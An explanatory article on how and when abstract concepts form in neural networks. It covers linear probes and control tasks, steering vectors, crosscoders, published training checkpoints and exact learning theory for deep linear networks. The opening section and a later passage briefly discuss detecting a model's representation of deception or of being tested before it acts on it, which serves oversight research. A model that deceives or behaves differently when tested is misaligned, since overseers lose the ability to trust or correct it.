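# When abstract concepts form in neural networks during training and with scale

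## What it means for a network to form a concept, and how that is measured

A neural network starts training with random weights and no concepts. By the end, a language model's internal activity differs in regular ways between sentences about animals and sentences about tools, between true statements and false ones, and in some models between ordinary use and a test. Some of these differences appear within the first one per cent of training and others much later, and some appear only in large models. Researchers in machine learning, cognitive science and AI safety have tried to work out what determines the order and whether it can be predicted.

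AI safety researchers care about when concepts form because they hope a model will represent deception or harm some time before it can competently deceive or harm anyone. Overseers would then have time to detect the representation, or to change the training so that it develops differently. The same applies to any safety-relevant concept, meaning one whose presence bears on oversight or harm, such as truth, toxicity, moral wrongness, a character trait or being tested. Some evidence suggests that internal change comes first. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, list several controlled settings in which a network's internals reorganise gradually while its test scores barely move, though most of these are small artificial tasks, such as modular arithmetic. The hope also depends on the measurements being trustworthy,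 and on the representation found early being the one that later drives behaviour.

### Training, loss and checkpoints

A network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. At one position, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls.

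Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each parameter, the training program works out how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and then moves all the parameters a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L

Here θ stands for the parameters, ∇L for the list of slopes, and η for the size of the move. Each update, on one batch of text, is called a step, and large models go through hundreds of thousands of them. The loss has no term for animals or morality, so any concepts the network forms are by-products of predicting text.

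A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights at one point in training. Researchers can compare stages of training by loading a series of checkpoints and applying the same test to each. They can also compare networks of different scale, which means the number of parameters and the amount of data and computation used in training.

### A concept as a direction, and the probe that finds it

When a language model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token. In a one-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, the list has 2,048 entries, so we can treat it as a point h in a space of 2,048 dimensions. A concept representation is a pattern in where these points fall. Often the pattern is a single direction w, and the points for inputs to which the concept applies lie further along w than the others do. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption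 that concepts generally take this form. Wang and colleagues use a slightly wider version, in which a concept with two alternatives needs one direction and a concept with C alternatives, such as part of speech, needs up to C − 1.

To find the direction, researchers usually train a linear probe. They collect activity from the network on labelled examples, leave the network itself alone, and fit a simple classifier to what they collected. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the linear probe as

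p(y | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

where y is the label, A is a table of weights with one row per label, b is a list of constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. With only two labels the formula reduces to p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and w is the candidate direction for the concept. The figure to report is accuracy on examples that played no part in fitting the probe.

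Probes are deliberately simple because a sufficiently powerful classifier with enough data can learn almost any labelling from activity that preserves the input, so its success would reveal little about the network. Even a linear probe has a milder form of this problem, because it can memorise words. For example, it might learn to label "table" and "river" as nouns when the network has no representation of nouns as a class.

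Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how much a probe memorises. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Memorisation could therefore account for nearly all of the second probe's accuracy, even though the two probes scored almost the same on the real task.

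Measuring selectivity can also reverse a conclusion based on accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second layer were more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer gave higher accuracy because word identity was easier to read from it. Something similar could happen between checkpoints. As a network gets better at distinguishing words, a probe could memorise them more easily, and its accuracy could rise without any change in how the network represents the concept. Wang and colleagues guard against this by training a control probe at every layer of every checkpoint they study and tracking selectivity instead of accuracy.

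*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is a poor imitation of language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible solution is a lookup table. The objection is strongest for concepts that depend on context, because a check on single words doesn't test how a probe handles context.

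### Steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Unlike a probe, a steering vector changes the model's activity as it runs. Researchers take a direction v, often the difference between the average activity on inputs with the concept and on inputs without it, and add a multiple of it to the activity h, giving h′ = h + αv. If the output changes in the expected way, the later layers respond to that direction. This result has limited meaning, because a large enough α can move the activity into regions it never reaches when the model runs normally. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait.

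Probes and steering vectors both require someone to choose the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild the activity as a sum of features,

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

under a constraint that keeps nearly all of the strengths f at zero for any one input. Each d is a direction. A person, or another model, then looks at the texts on which a feature is active and guesses what it stands for.

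Separate autoencoders for two checkpoints produce two lists of features that may not match, which makes it hard to follow one concept through training. A crosscoder solves this by sharing the strengths f across all checkpoints while giving each checkpoint its own directions d. If a feature's direction has almost no length at early checkpoints and grows later, the feature formed in between. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), for example, follows features across 32 checkpoints of Pythia models, 20 of them from the first 7% of training.

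### Broad concepts and composed concepts

An abstract concept can be broad or composed. A broad concept groups many items that share properties, as "animal" groups canaries, salmon and dogs, which all move, eat and breathe. A composed concept depends on how several parts of the input combine. For example, an act may be wrong only because of its motive. There is no reason to expect a network to learn both kinds at the same point in training.

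Two sets of test sentences in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) both test for "morality", but they differ in how well individual words predict the answer. In the first set, each pair of sentences differs by a single loaded word. For example, a woman is betrayed in one sentence and greeted in the other. In the second set, the verb stays the same and a mild word determines the moral judgment. For example, someone lies to her parents to protect or humiliate her brother, or a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent or guilty prisoner. A classifier based only on which words occur, without a language model, reaches 86% accuracy on the first set and 63% on the second.

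Word-level controls are inconclusive for the second set, so Reblitz-Richardson used a different check. The composed pairs come in four kinds, which vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three kinds and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of their deciding words. On the fully trained OLMo-2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters, the probe scored 84.8%, compared with 59.8% for the word-only classifier. This is good evidence that the model represents something about the moral character of the whole sentence. It also means that a date for when a model "learns morality" is nearly meaningless unless one knows which kind of test produced it.

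### Readable, robust, used

"Emerged" is ambiguous too. In the weakest sense, a concept has emerged when a probe can read it. The onset is the first checkpoint, or the smallest model, at which a stated measure passes a stated threshold, so it depends on the choice of both. Reblitz-Richardson puts the onset at the first checkpoint where accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reaches 70%. For the composed moral pairs, this is step 5,000, though single splits of the data gave onsets from step 4,000 to step 7,000. In the same model and on the same sentences, accuracy in the check on an unseen kind of pair passed 70% by step 3,000. Wang and colleagues use no threshold and instead date a concept to the steepest rise in selectivity per unit of logarithmic training time. Dates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

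A stricter sense asks whether the representation is robust to disturbance. This is useful partly because probe accuracy can reach its ceiling early and then stop registering change. Reblitz-Richardson adds random noise to the activity and records the critical noise, the smallest amount that brings the probe below 60%:

σ* = min { σ : accuracy on h + ε is below 0.6 }, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

A high critical noise means that the two classes lie far apart or that the activity carries the distinction redundantly; the measure does not separate these. It also depends on the size of the activity, a flaw that Reblitz-Richardson identified and corrected. Activity in the late layers of OLMo-2 1B is about eight times as large as in the early ones, so the same noise disturbs the late layers much less, and they look more robust than they are. The flaw also distorts comparisons over time. For single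 loaded words, raw critical noise fell from about 18 at step 4,000 to under 5 at step 36,000, but the decline disappeared after rescaling for the size of the activity.

In the strictest sense, a network has formed a concept when it uses the concept's representation to produce its output. Information can be readable from a network's activity without affecting that output, so the usual test is to remove the representation and check whether the model's predictions get worse. If w is the concept's direction, scaled to length one, the operation h′ = h − (w·h)w removes the part of the activity h that lies along it. Worse predictions suggest that the model relies on the representation. Unchanged predictions are harder to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, recommends in its teaching notes plotting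 two measures across checkpoints. Probe accuracy shows when a concept becomes readable, and the effect of removal shows when a component becomes necessary.

For oversight, the most important sense of forming a concept is that the network uses it, which is also the sense that takes the most work to establish. Studies that follow probe accuracy across checkpoints assume that this accuracy tracks what the model is learning, but according to Wang and colleagues, nobody has independently validated that assumption.

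### Open checkpoints, and how much training a step represents

This research depends on developers who publish their checkpoints. The most widely used collection is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on two versions of one text collection, for a total of 16 models. Within each version, all sizes were trained on the same text in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at the start, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps.

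Each Pythia training step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and the full 143,000 steps cover about 300 billion. A concept with an onset at step 1,000 therefore appears very early, after about 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7% of training.

Pythia's conversion from steps to tokens does not always carry over to other collections. *OLMo* (2024) reports that the first OLMo models, from the non-profit institute Ai2, came with more than 500 checkpoints at 1,000-step intervals. Ai2 has released checkpoints for OLMo 2 at least as densely. In Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, step 10,000 is labelled as 21 billion tokens, the same rate as Pythia's, but the whole run was far longer, at 4 trillion tokens according to *Learning is Forgetting* (2026). LLM360 Amber, described by Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) in *LLM360*, used larger batches, and a set of GPT-2 replications in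 *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) used much smaller ones.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens per step | Tokens by step 1,000 | Share of training by step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 2.1 million | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1 billion | 2.1 million | 2.1 billion | 0.05% |
| LLM360 Amber | 6.7 billion | 4.6 million | 4.6 billion | 0.4% |
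| GPT-2 replications | 117 and 345 million | 0.5 million | 0.5 billion | 0.25% |

Checkpoint spacing also matters. Amber's 360 checkpoints are about 3.5 billion tokens apart over 1.26 trillion tokens of training, so they can't be used to track changes within the first 2 billion tokens, where Pythia has a dozen checkpoints. Repeat runs are needed too, because a single run cannot show whether events would happen in the same order from a different random start. The GPT-2 replications include five random starts for each model size, but these models are very small by current standards.

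As of early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published intermediate pretraining checkpoints for any of their leading models. Companies that publish final weights usually disclose little about the training that produced them. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found no intermediate checkpoints for Llama 2, Mistral or Qwen, and *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes the training dynamics of the LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models as still largely undisclosed. Documentation is not clearly improving either. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 releases on what their developers disclosed about pretraining, though it did not score checkpoints specifically. Between successive releases in a family, the score fell in 11 cases and rose in six.

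Some less prominent developers are exceptions. VentureBeat reported that Arcee released a single checkpoint of its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large from before instruction tuning, though one checkpoint cannot show when a concept formed. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) announced six models of up to 375 billion parameters with checkpoints from every stage of training, four of them trained on the same data with the same recipe. The release may still be incomplete for the largest model, whose model card, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, lists only the final checkpoint as available, with the intermediate ones to follow.

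For now, most public evidence about timing comes from models that are small, old or both. *Introducing Olmicro*, Ai2's announcement of a successor to Pythia on 30 November 2026, notes that the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects. Olmicro has 1,707 checkpoints and a modern design, but its largest model has only 2.7 billion parameters. Researchers can use such models to find when a network starts to tell nouns from verbs, or cruel words from kind ones. The models are poorly suited to studying concepts that only highly capable models form, and evaluation awareness, a model's representation of whether it is being tested, may well be one of those.

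## Exact theory: why simple networks learn broad categories before narrow ones

Checkpoints can show when a concept formed in a particular model, but not why it formed then or whether the timing could have been predicted. For deep linear networks, a very simple kind of network, a formula both explains and predicts the timing. The best-known version is in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), in which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli wanted to explain how people learn to sort the world into categories. It is based on a solution the same researchers published in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) credits Fukumizu with a related exact solution from 1998.

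In these networks, every distinction has a strength that one can calculate from the training data before training starts. The network learns strong distinctions first. If the data have the structure of a family tree, broad distinctions are stronger than fine ones, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish, a pattern called progressive differentiation.

### A network that predicts the properties of things

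The network takes in an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties. The input x has one entry per item, with a 1 for the item present and 0 elsewhere. A first table of weights turns x into hidden activity, h = W₁x, and a second turns h into predictions, ŷ = W₂h. The network is linear because its units only add up weighted inputs. Multiplying W₂ by W₁ would give a single table that makes the same predictions, so the second layer doesn't let the network compute anything new, though it does change how the network learns.

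Saxe and colleagues illustrate the theory with four items and seven properties:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The loss is half the squared difference between the true properties y and the predictions ŷ. After each item, gradient descent with step size η changes the weights by

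ΔW₁ = η W₂ᵀ(y − ŷ)xᵀ

ΔW₂ = η (y − ŷ)hᵀ

where ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places. The change in each layer is multiplied by something from the other layer: W₂ appears in the first line, and h, which depends on W₁, in the second. If both layers start with tiny weights, both learn slowly at first.

When η is small, the weights hardly move during one pass through the items. One can then add up the changes over a whole pass and treat time as continuous:

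τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σʸˣ − W₂W₁Σˣ)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σʸˣ − W₂W₁Σˣ)W₁ᵀ

Time t counts passes through the data, and τ = 1/η. The equations depend on the data only through two matrices. Σˣ, the sum of xxᵀ over the items, measures how much the inputs overlap. Σʸˣ, the sum of yxᵀ, shows which properties go with which inputs. In the example no two inputs overlap, so Σˣ is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and Σʸˣ is the table above. Both matrices are sums, as in the 2013 paper. The 2018 paper uses averages instead, which rescale the strengths and τ.

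### Splitting the table into modes

The two equations are hard to solve as they stand, because every weight affects every other. The singular value decomposition untangles them. It rewrites any table as a sum of simple patterns, called modes:

Σʸˣ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode has a vector v that gives every item a position, a vector u that gives every property a position, and a singular value s that gives the strength of the link between v and u. The v vectors of different modes are at right angles to one another, and so are the u vectors.

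The example has four modes. One has the same value for every item, with v = (½, ½, ½, ½). The next separates animals from plants, with v = (½, ½, −½, −½). On the property side of that mode, "moves" has a large positive value and "has roots" a large negative one. "Flies" and "swims" have smaller positive values, and "has bark" and "has petals" have negative values closer to zero. "Grows" has a value of zero because it does not separate animals from plants. Of the last two modes, one separates canary from salmon and the other separates oak from rose.

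Counting shared properties gives the singular values. Each item has three properties, shares two with its nearest neighbour (canary and salmon both grow and move) and shares one with each of the other two items. For each mode, s² is the total number of properties an item shares with each item on its own side of the distinction, itself included, minus the total it shares with each item on the other side. This gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 for the mode that treats all items alike, 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 for animals against plants, and 3 − 2 = 1 for each of the narrow distinctions. The singular values are therefore √7, √3, 1 and 1.

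### How one mode grows

Rewriting the weights in terms of modes, and assuming that each mode starts out separate from the others, breaks the problem into independent pieces. In each piece, c is the strength with which the first layer carries the mode, d is the strength with which the second layer carries it, and

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

The product a = cd is the strength of the mode in the network's predictions, and its target is s. With small starting weights, c and d are roughly equal. Setting them equal gives

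τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a limit. When a is small, it grows in proportion to itself, at a rate set by s. As a approaches s, the remaining error shrinks and growth stops. The solution for a mode that starts at strength a₀ is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

This curve is S-shaped: a long flat stretch, a quick rise and a levelling off. If the mode starts at a small strength ε, the time it takes to come within ε of its target is approximately

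t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

The logarithm changes slowly, so the factor 1/s determines the order in which the network learns the modes. Doubling a mode's strength roughly halves its learning time.

The S-shaped curve can look like a sudden insight. The rise from 10% to 90% of full strength takes 2.2τ/s however small the starting weights are, but the wait before it grows without limit as they shrink. A network can therefore spend most of its training apparently learning nothing about a distinction and then learn it quickly, even though the data, step size and learning rule never change.

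The solution also describes the hidden layer, where concepts are represented. Each mode has its own direction there, and an item's position along that direction is √a times its value in v. On the animal–plant direction, canary and salmon are both at +½√a, and oak and rose are both at −½√a. Because of the square root, the distinction develops earlier in the hidden layer than in the predictions. The two groups reach half their final separation when the mode has reached only a quarter of its final strength in the output. The lead is short, about a third of τ for animals against plants. A probe could read the distinction even before training, because random starting weights already put the four items at four different points. The theory predicts when a concept's influence on the output grows, which is closer to when the network uses the concept than to when a probe can read it.

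### One layer of weights learns everything at once

A network with a single table of weights, ŷ = Wx, can learn the same four items. Each of its modes has a strength b that follows

τ db/dt = s − b

so that, starting from near zero, b(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)). Nothing multiplies the error by the current strength, so there is no slow start and no S shape. The singular value sets how high each mode rises but has no effect on the rate. At any moment, all the modes have covered the same fraction of the distance to their targets.

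The table compares the two networks for a starting strength of ε = 0.001.

| Mode | Strength s | Two layers: halfway | Two layers: within ε of target | One layer: halfway | One layer: within ε of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items alike | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49τ | 2.98τ | 0.69τ | 7.88τ |
| Animals against plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15τ | 4.31τ | 0.69τ | 7.46τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 3.45τ | 6.91τ | 0.69τ | 6.91τ |
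| Oak against rose | 1 | 3.45τ | 6.91τ | 0.69τ | 6.91τ |

With a step size of 0.01, τ is 100 passes, and the two-layer network finishes learning the animal–plant distinction after about 431 passes and the narrower distinctions after about 691. The one-layer network does not learn the broad distinction first. Its strongest mode comes within ε of its target slightly later than the others, because it starts further away.

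The 2013 paper extends the equation to any depth. With L layers of weights, and equal starting strength in each, a mode follows

τ da/dt = L a^(2 − 2/L) (s − a)

Setting L to 1 or 2 gives the two equations above. For any larger L, if a stronger mode and a weaker one start at the same value, the stronger one stays ahead throughout training. The order of learning therefore depends on having at least two layers that multiply each other, and every modern language model has many more.

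### Passing errors

Learning one mode at a time has an odd side effect. A network can come to predict something false that nothing in its data supports, and later drop it. The prediction that a salmon flies is the sum of what each mode contributes. The mode for all items contributes ¼ once the network has learned it, the animal–plant mode contributes another ¼, and the canary–salmon mode contributes −½. If each mode finished before the next began, the predictions would go through these stages:

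| Prediction | After "all items alike" | After "animals against plants" | After the narrow modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary flies | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Salmon flies | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Oak flies | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak moves | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At each stage, the network predicts the same value for all the items it cannot yet distinguish, and that value is their average. Only the canary, one of the four items, can fly, so the network at first predicts flight with a value of 1/4 for every item. Once it distinguishes animals from plants, it predicts 1/2 for both animals, because one of the two flies. The salmon's value returns to zero only when the network distinguishes it from the canary.

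The clean steps of 0.25 and 0.5 are limits for extremely small starting weights. With ε = 0.001, the modes overlap, and the formula gives a peak of about 0.38 for "salmon flies" at 2.6τ. With ε = 0.000001, the peak is about 0.48.

This can happen because gradient descent lowers the total error, even if a single prediction gets worse. In the example, the total squared error starts at 12 and each mode removes s² of it, so the total falls to 5, then 2, then 0. The error on "salmon flies" rises during the first two stages. Saxe and colleagues call such episodes illusory correlations and connect them with reports of children who think that worms have bones. They also prove that a one-layer network never has them. Starting from zero, it would keep "salmon flies" at exactly zero, because its modes grow in step and their contributions cancel.

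So a wrong answer from a checkpoint halfway through training may only mean that the network has learned the broad category but not the narrow one. The error is permanent if the network is too small to learn the narrow category, which is the simplest case of a concept that needs a minimum model size. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* notes that a network with fewer hidden units than modes learns only the strongest modes. With two hidden units, the example network would learn to separate animals from plants and then stop, predicting 0.5 for "salmon flies" however long it trained.

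### Why broad distinctions are the strong ones

Four hand-picked items cannot show that broad distinctions are stronger in general, so Saxe and colleagues used a model of data that imitates evolution. Each property starts at the top of a tree with a value of +1 or −1, chosen by a coin flip. The value passes down the branches to the items at the tips, with a small chance of changing sign on each branch. Repeating this for many properties gives a dataset in which two items are more alike the more recently their branches split.

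Write q_k for the similarity of two items whose last common ancestor is at level k, counting from 0 at the top. Similarity here means the dot product of their property lists, which for lists of zeros and ones is the number of shared properties. Let P be the number of items and M_k the number of branching points or tips at level k. For a tree with regular branching, the modes that separate the branches at level l have

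s_l² = P × [ (q_l − q_(l−1))/M_l + (q_(l+1) − q_l)/M_(l+1) + … ]

where the sum runs down to the tips, and q_(−1) counts as zero. Closer relatives are more alike, so every term is positive. Each step down the tree removes a term from the front of the sum, which makes s smaller. Finer distinctions must therefore be weaker, and a network with two layers must learn them later.

The four items fit the formula, with q equal to 1, 2 and 3 and M equal to 1, 2 and 4. For the top level, 4 × (1 + ½ + ¼) = 7. Dropping the first term leaves 3, and dropping the second as well leaves 1.

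A broad distinction involves more items and properties than a narrow one, so the network gets more evidence for it. If branches split many ways and each level adds the same amount of similarity, the time to learn a level grows roughly with the square root of the number of categories at that level. For example, in a tree where every branch splits into 16, each level takes about four times as long to learn as the one above it.

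The strength of a distinction depends on the whole dataset, so small changes elsewhere in the data can change it. Saxe and colleagues give the canary and the rose one more property, "brightly coloured". The animal–plant mode keeps its strength of √3, but two new modes replace the canary–salmon and oak–rose modes. One separates bright items from dull ones (s ≈ 1.36), and the other separates the canary and oak from the salmon and rose (s = 1). The network now sorts the salmon into different categories, even though the salmon's own properties have not changed. Predicting when a network will form a concept would require knowing everything else in its training data that shares items or properties with that concept.

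### When a middle level comes first

People often name things fastest at a middle level, saying "bird" sooner than "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues asked what data would make a network learn that level first. They used the same counting rule as before, in which s² for a level equals an item's total similarity to its own category, including its similarity to itself, minus its total similarity to one neighbouring category at the same level.

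In an example with two birds, two fish, two trees and two flowers, each item has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.6 to the other member of its small group, 0.3 to each member of the neighbouring group (a bird to a fish) and 0 to anything in the other kingdom. For animals against plants, s² = 1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.2. For birds against fish, s² = 1 + 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.0, so the network learns the broad distinction first, as usual. If the 0.3 becomes −0.3, so that birds and fish tend to have opposite properties, the two values of s² swap and the network learns the middle level first.

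Saxe and colleagues describe the condition as sufficiently strong negative similarity between categories. Their formula implies that the middle level is learned first exactly when neighbouring groups within a kingdom are less alike than items from different kingdoms. A bird–fish similarity of −0.1 would not be enough if animal–plant similarity were −0.2. The condition is demanding, since it requires a canary to have less in common with a salmon than with an oak. The evolutionary tree can never meet it, because closer relatives in the tree are always more alike. Negative similarity also needs a suitable coding, such as −1 for an absent property, since lists of zeros and ones cannot have a negative dot product.

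### Categories too faint to learn

The formulas so far assume clean data, in which every category leaves a visible pattern. Real categories sit among many irrelevant items and properties. Saxe and colleagues modelled this with a large table of N_o objects and N_f properties that hides a single category of K_o objects and K_f properties. An object in the category has each of the category's properties with probability p. Every other entry in the table is a 1 with a lower probability q. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as

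SNR = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q))

and the category's coherence as

C = SNR × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

If C is 1 or less, the network never learns the category, however long it trains. Random entries produce modes of their own, and a category below the threshold is too weak to stand out from them. With enough hidden units, the network can still memorise the whole table, but none of its modes lines up with the category.

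For a category of 40 objects and 40 properties among 1,000 objects and 1,600 properties, K_oK_f is 1,600 and √(N_oN_f) is about 1,265, so C = 1.26 × SNR. The SNR is 1 if, for example, category members have each of the 40 properties 40% of the time, against a background rate of 10%. At that SNR, the category is just above the threshold, and one of 35 objects and 35 properties would be just below it.

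Saxe and colleagues say that such a network can "easily" learn the larger category, which seems too strong. Their own recovery formula gives a squared overlap of only about 0.19 between the learned property pattern and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. If category members had each property half the time instead, C would rise to about 2.25 and the squared overlap to about 0.51. The threshold is exact only for very large tables, but it helps explain why some concepts with weak statistical signals are learned late, while those with signals weaker than the noise are never learned.

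### The assumptions, and which of them later work has relaxed

The exact solution needs slow learning, small starting weights, uncorrelated inputs and linear units. Real language models violate all of these to some degree.

Slow learning means that η must be much smaller than 1/s₁, where s₁ is the largest singular value. In the example, 1/s₁ is 0.38. Under this condition, the effects of the random order of the items average out. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) models this randomness by adding a noise term to the equations, but it still assumes uncorrelated inputs and, to separate the modes, balanced and aligned weights. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) studies step sizes too large for the original analysis.

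The ordering depends on small starting weights, which keep the two layers roughly in balance and the modes roughly independent, and create the long wait during which strong modes pull ahead. A wide network that starts from larger weights can enter the "lazy regime." According to the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), training then behaves as if the network were linear in its weights, much as a one-layer network is. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives exact two-layer solutions for the whole range between this regime and the "rich" one, in which the network builds new internal features. The balance between the layers is also critical, and *Get rich quick* (2024) solves a minimal model in which they start out unequal. The theory does not describe a network that has already learned a lot when training begins, so it explains little about fine-tuning.

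Uncorrelated inputs are unrealistic for data like text, where words overlap in meaning and occur together. In the journal version of the 2018 paper, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli work through a special case and find that correlations speed up learning when they align with the distinction the task needs and slow it down when they don't. There is no general formula for correlated inputs, and *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) describes closed-form solutions as intractable even in linear networks.

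Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, made progress by assuming a symmetry in the data instead. They consider two concepts with two values each, such as shape and colour, and measure the direction from circle to square twice, once among red objects and once among blue ones. The cosine of the angle between the two directions, α, is 1 if shape has a single direction whatever the colour. A probe trained on red objects then also works on blue ones. By the end of training, α settles at

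α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

Here ν_x compares the strength of the shape–colour combination in the inputs with the strength of shape alone, and ν_y does the same for the targets. If both are 0.25, α ends at 0.6.

During training, α can overshoot its final value. If shape is the stronger pattern overall, α starts below its final value and the starting weights are very small, α rises close to 1 and stays there for a long time before falling. As with passing errors, this happens because the network learns shape before it learns the weaker combination of shape and colour. A concept direction can therefore be cleaner at an intermediate checkpoint than in the finished model. Yang and colleagues trained small image networks from 20 random starts and found that larger starting weights lowered the highest α the networks reached, as the theory predicts.

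The formula assumes linear units, but the 2013 paper also compared it with a network of tanh units, which flatten large values. That network was trained on 32 items with 1,000 properties each, drawn from a five-level tree. Its learning curves were close to the formula's, though Saxe and colleagues warn that the match probably depends on the task. Yang and colleagues have since derived equations for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width. With units that flatten out at both ends, the results stay close to the linear ones. With ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, α depends much more on the inputs and less on the targets. The exact theory does not yet cover deep nonlinear networks.

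*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) provides the closest link to language models. It tracks the singular values of a table of scores that a simplified model gives to possible next words in each context. Here too, the larger singular values grew first. They levelled off at their targets when the model was trained with squared error, but kept growing without limit, in the same order, with the loss that language models use. This suggests that the ordering does not depend on squared error, although the model is much simpler than a transformer trained on the web.

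### What the theory leaves out

None of this work measured a safety-relevant concept. By analogy, a network should be late to form a concept that few items and few properties depend on. But nobody has an item-by-property table for deception or for being tested, so we can't calculate a singular value for either concept.

Composed concepts are a harder problem. Saxe and colleagues list context-dependent computation, reasoning about other minds and working out who did what to whom among the abilities that need nonlinear processing. Moral judgments often need all three. Suppose it is right to jail the guilty and free the innocent, and wrong to jail the innocent and free the guilty. Suppose also that the input codes the action and the prisoner separately. A linear network scores each act by adding one number for the action to one number for the prisoner. The two right acts then have the same total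 score as the two wrong acts, so the network cannot score both right acts above both wrong ones. If each of the four cases had its own input entry, the network could memorize them, but it could not judge a new one.

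## Theory for data built from parts: why some abstractions come late

A deep linear network learns the most general distinctions first, separating animals from plants before it separates canaries from salmon. Theory for data assembled from parts seems to give the opposite order. Networks tend to learn the frequencies of single elements first, then local combinations, and only later the hidden variable that generated the whole example. Much of the difference comes from the data. In the animal example, the input names the item, and being an animal directly affects many of its properties. But a sentence about a wrongful act may contain no single word that indicates the act was wrong.

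### Simple statistics first

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found that networks first learn something close to a linear classifier and only later learn more complicated functions. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) asked which features of the data a network relies on at each stage. They made three imitations of the training set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The simplest kept only the average image of each class and the covariances, which measure how pairs of pixels vary together. The other two came from image generators and kept progressively more of the higher-order statistics, which involve three or more pixels at a time.

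Refinetti and colleagues trained the same network from the same starting weights on real photographs and on each of the three imitations, and always tested it on real photographs. As long as two training sets give the same test accuracy, the network is presumably not yet using whatever distinguishes them. The crudest imitation gave the same test accuracy as real photographs for about the first 50 steps, and the better ones did so for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. They conjecture that networks in general use increasingly high-order statistics as training proceeds, and call this a distributional simplicity bias.

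The sequence can be derived for a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The neuron's weights first turn towards m = μ₊ − μ₋, the difference between the two class averages. They then turn towards C⁻¹m, where C is the covariance within the classes. Finally, a correction from fourth-order statistics moves the neuron's boundary closer to the best possible one. The boundary is flat throughout, so the neuron takes more of the data's statistics into account without computing a more complicated kind of function.

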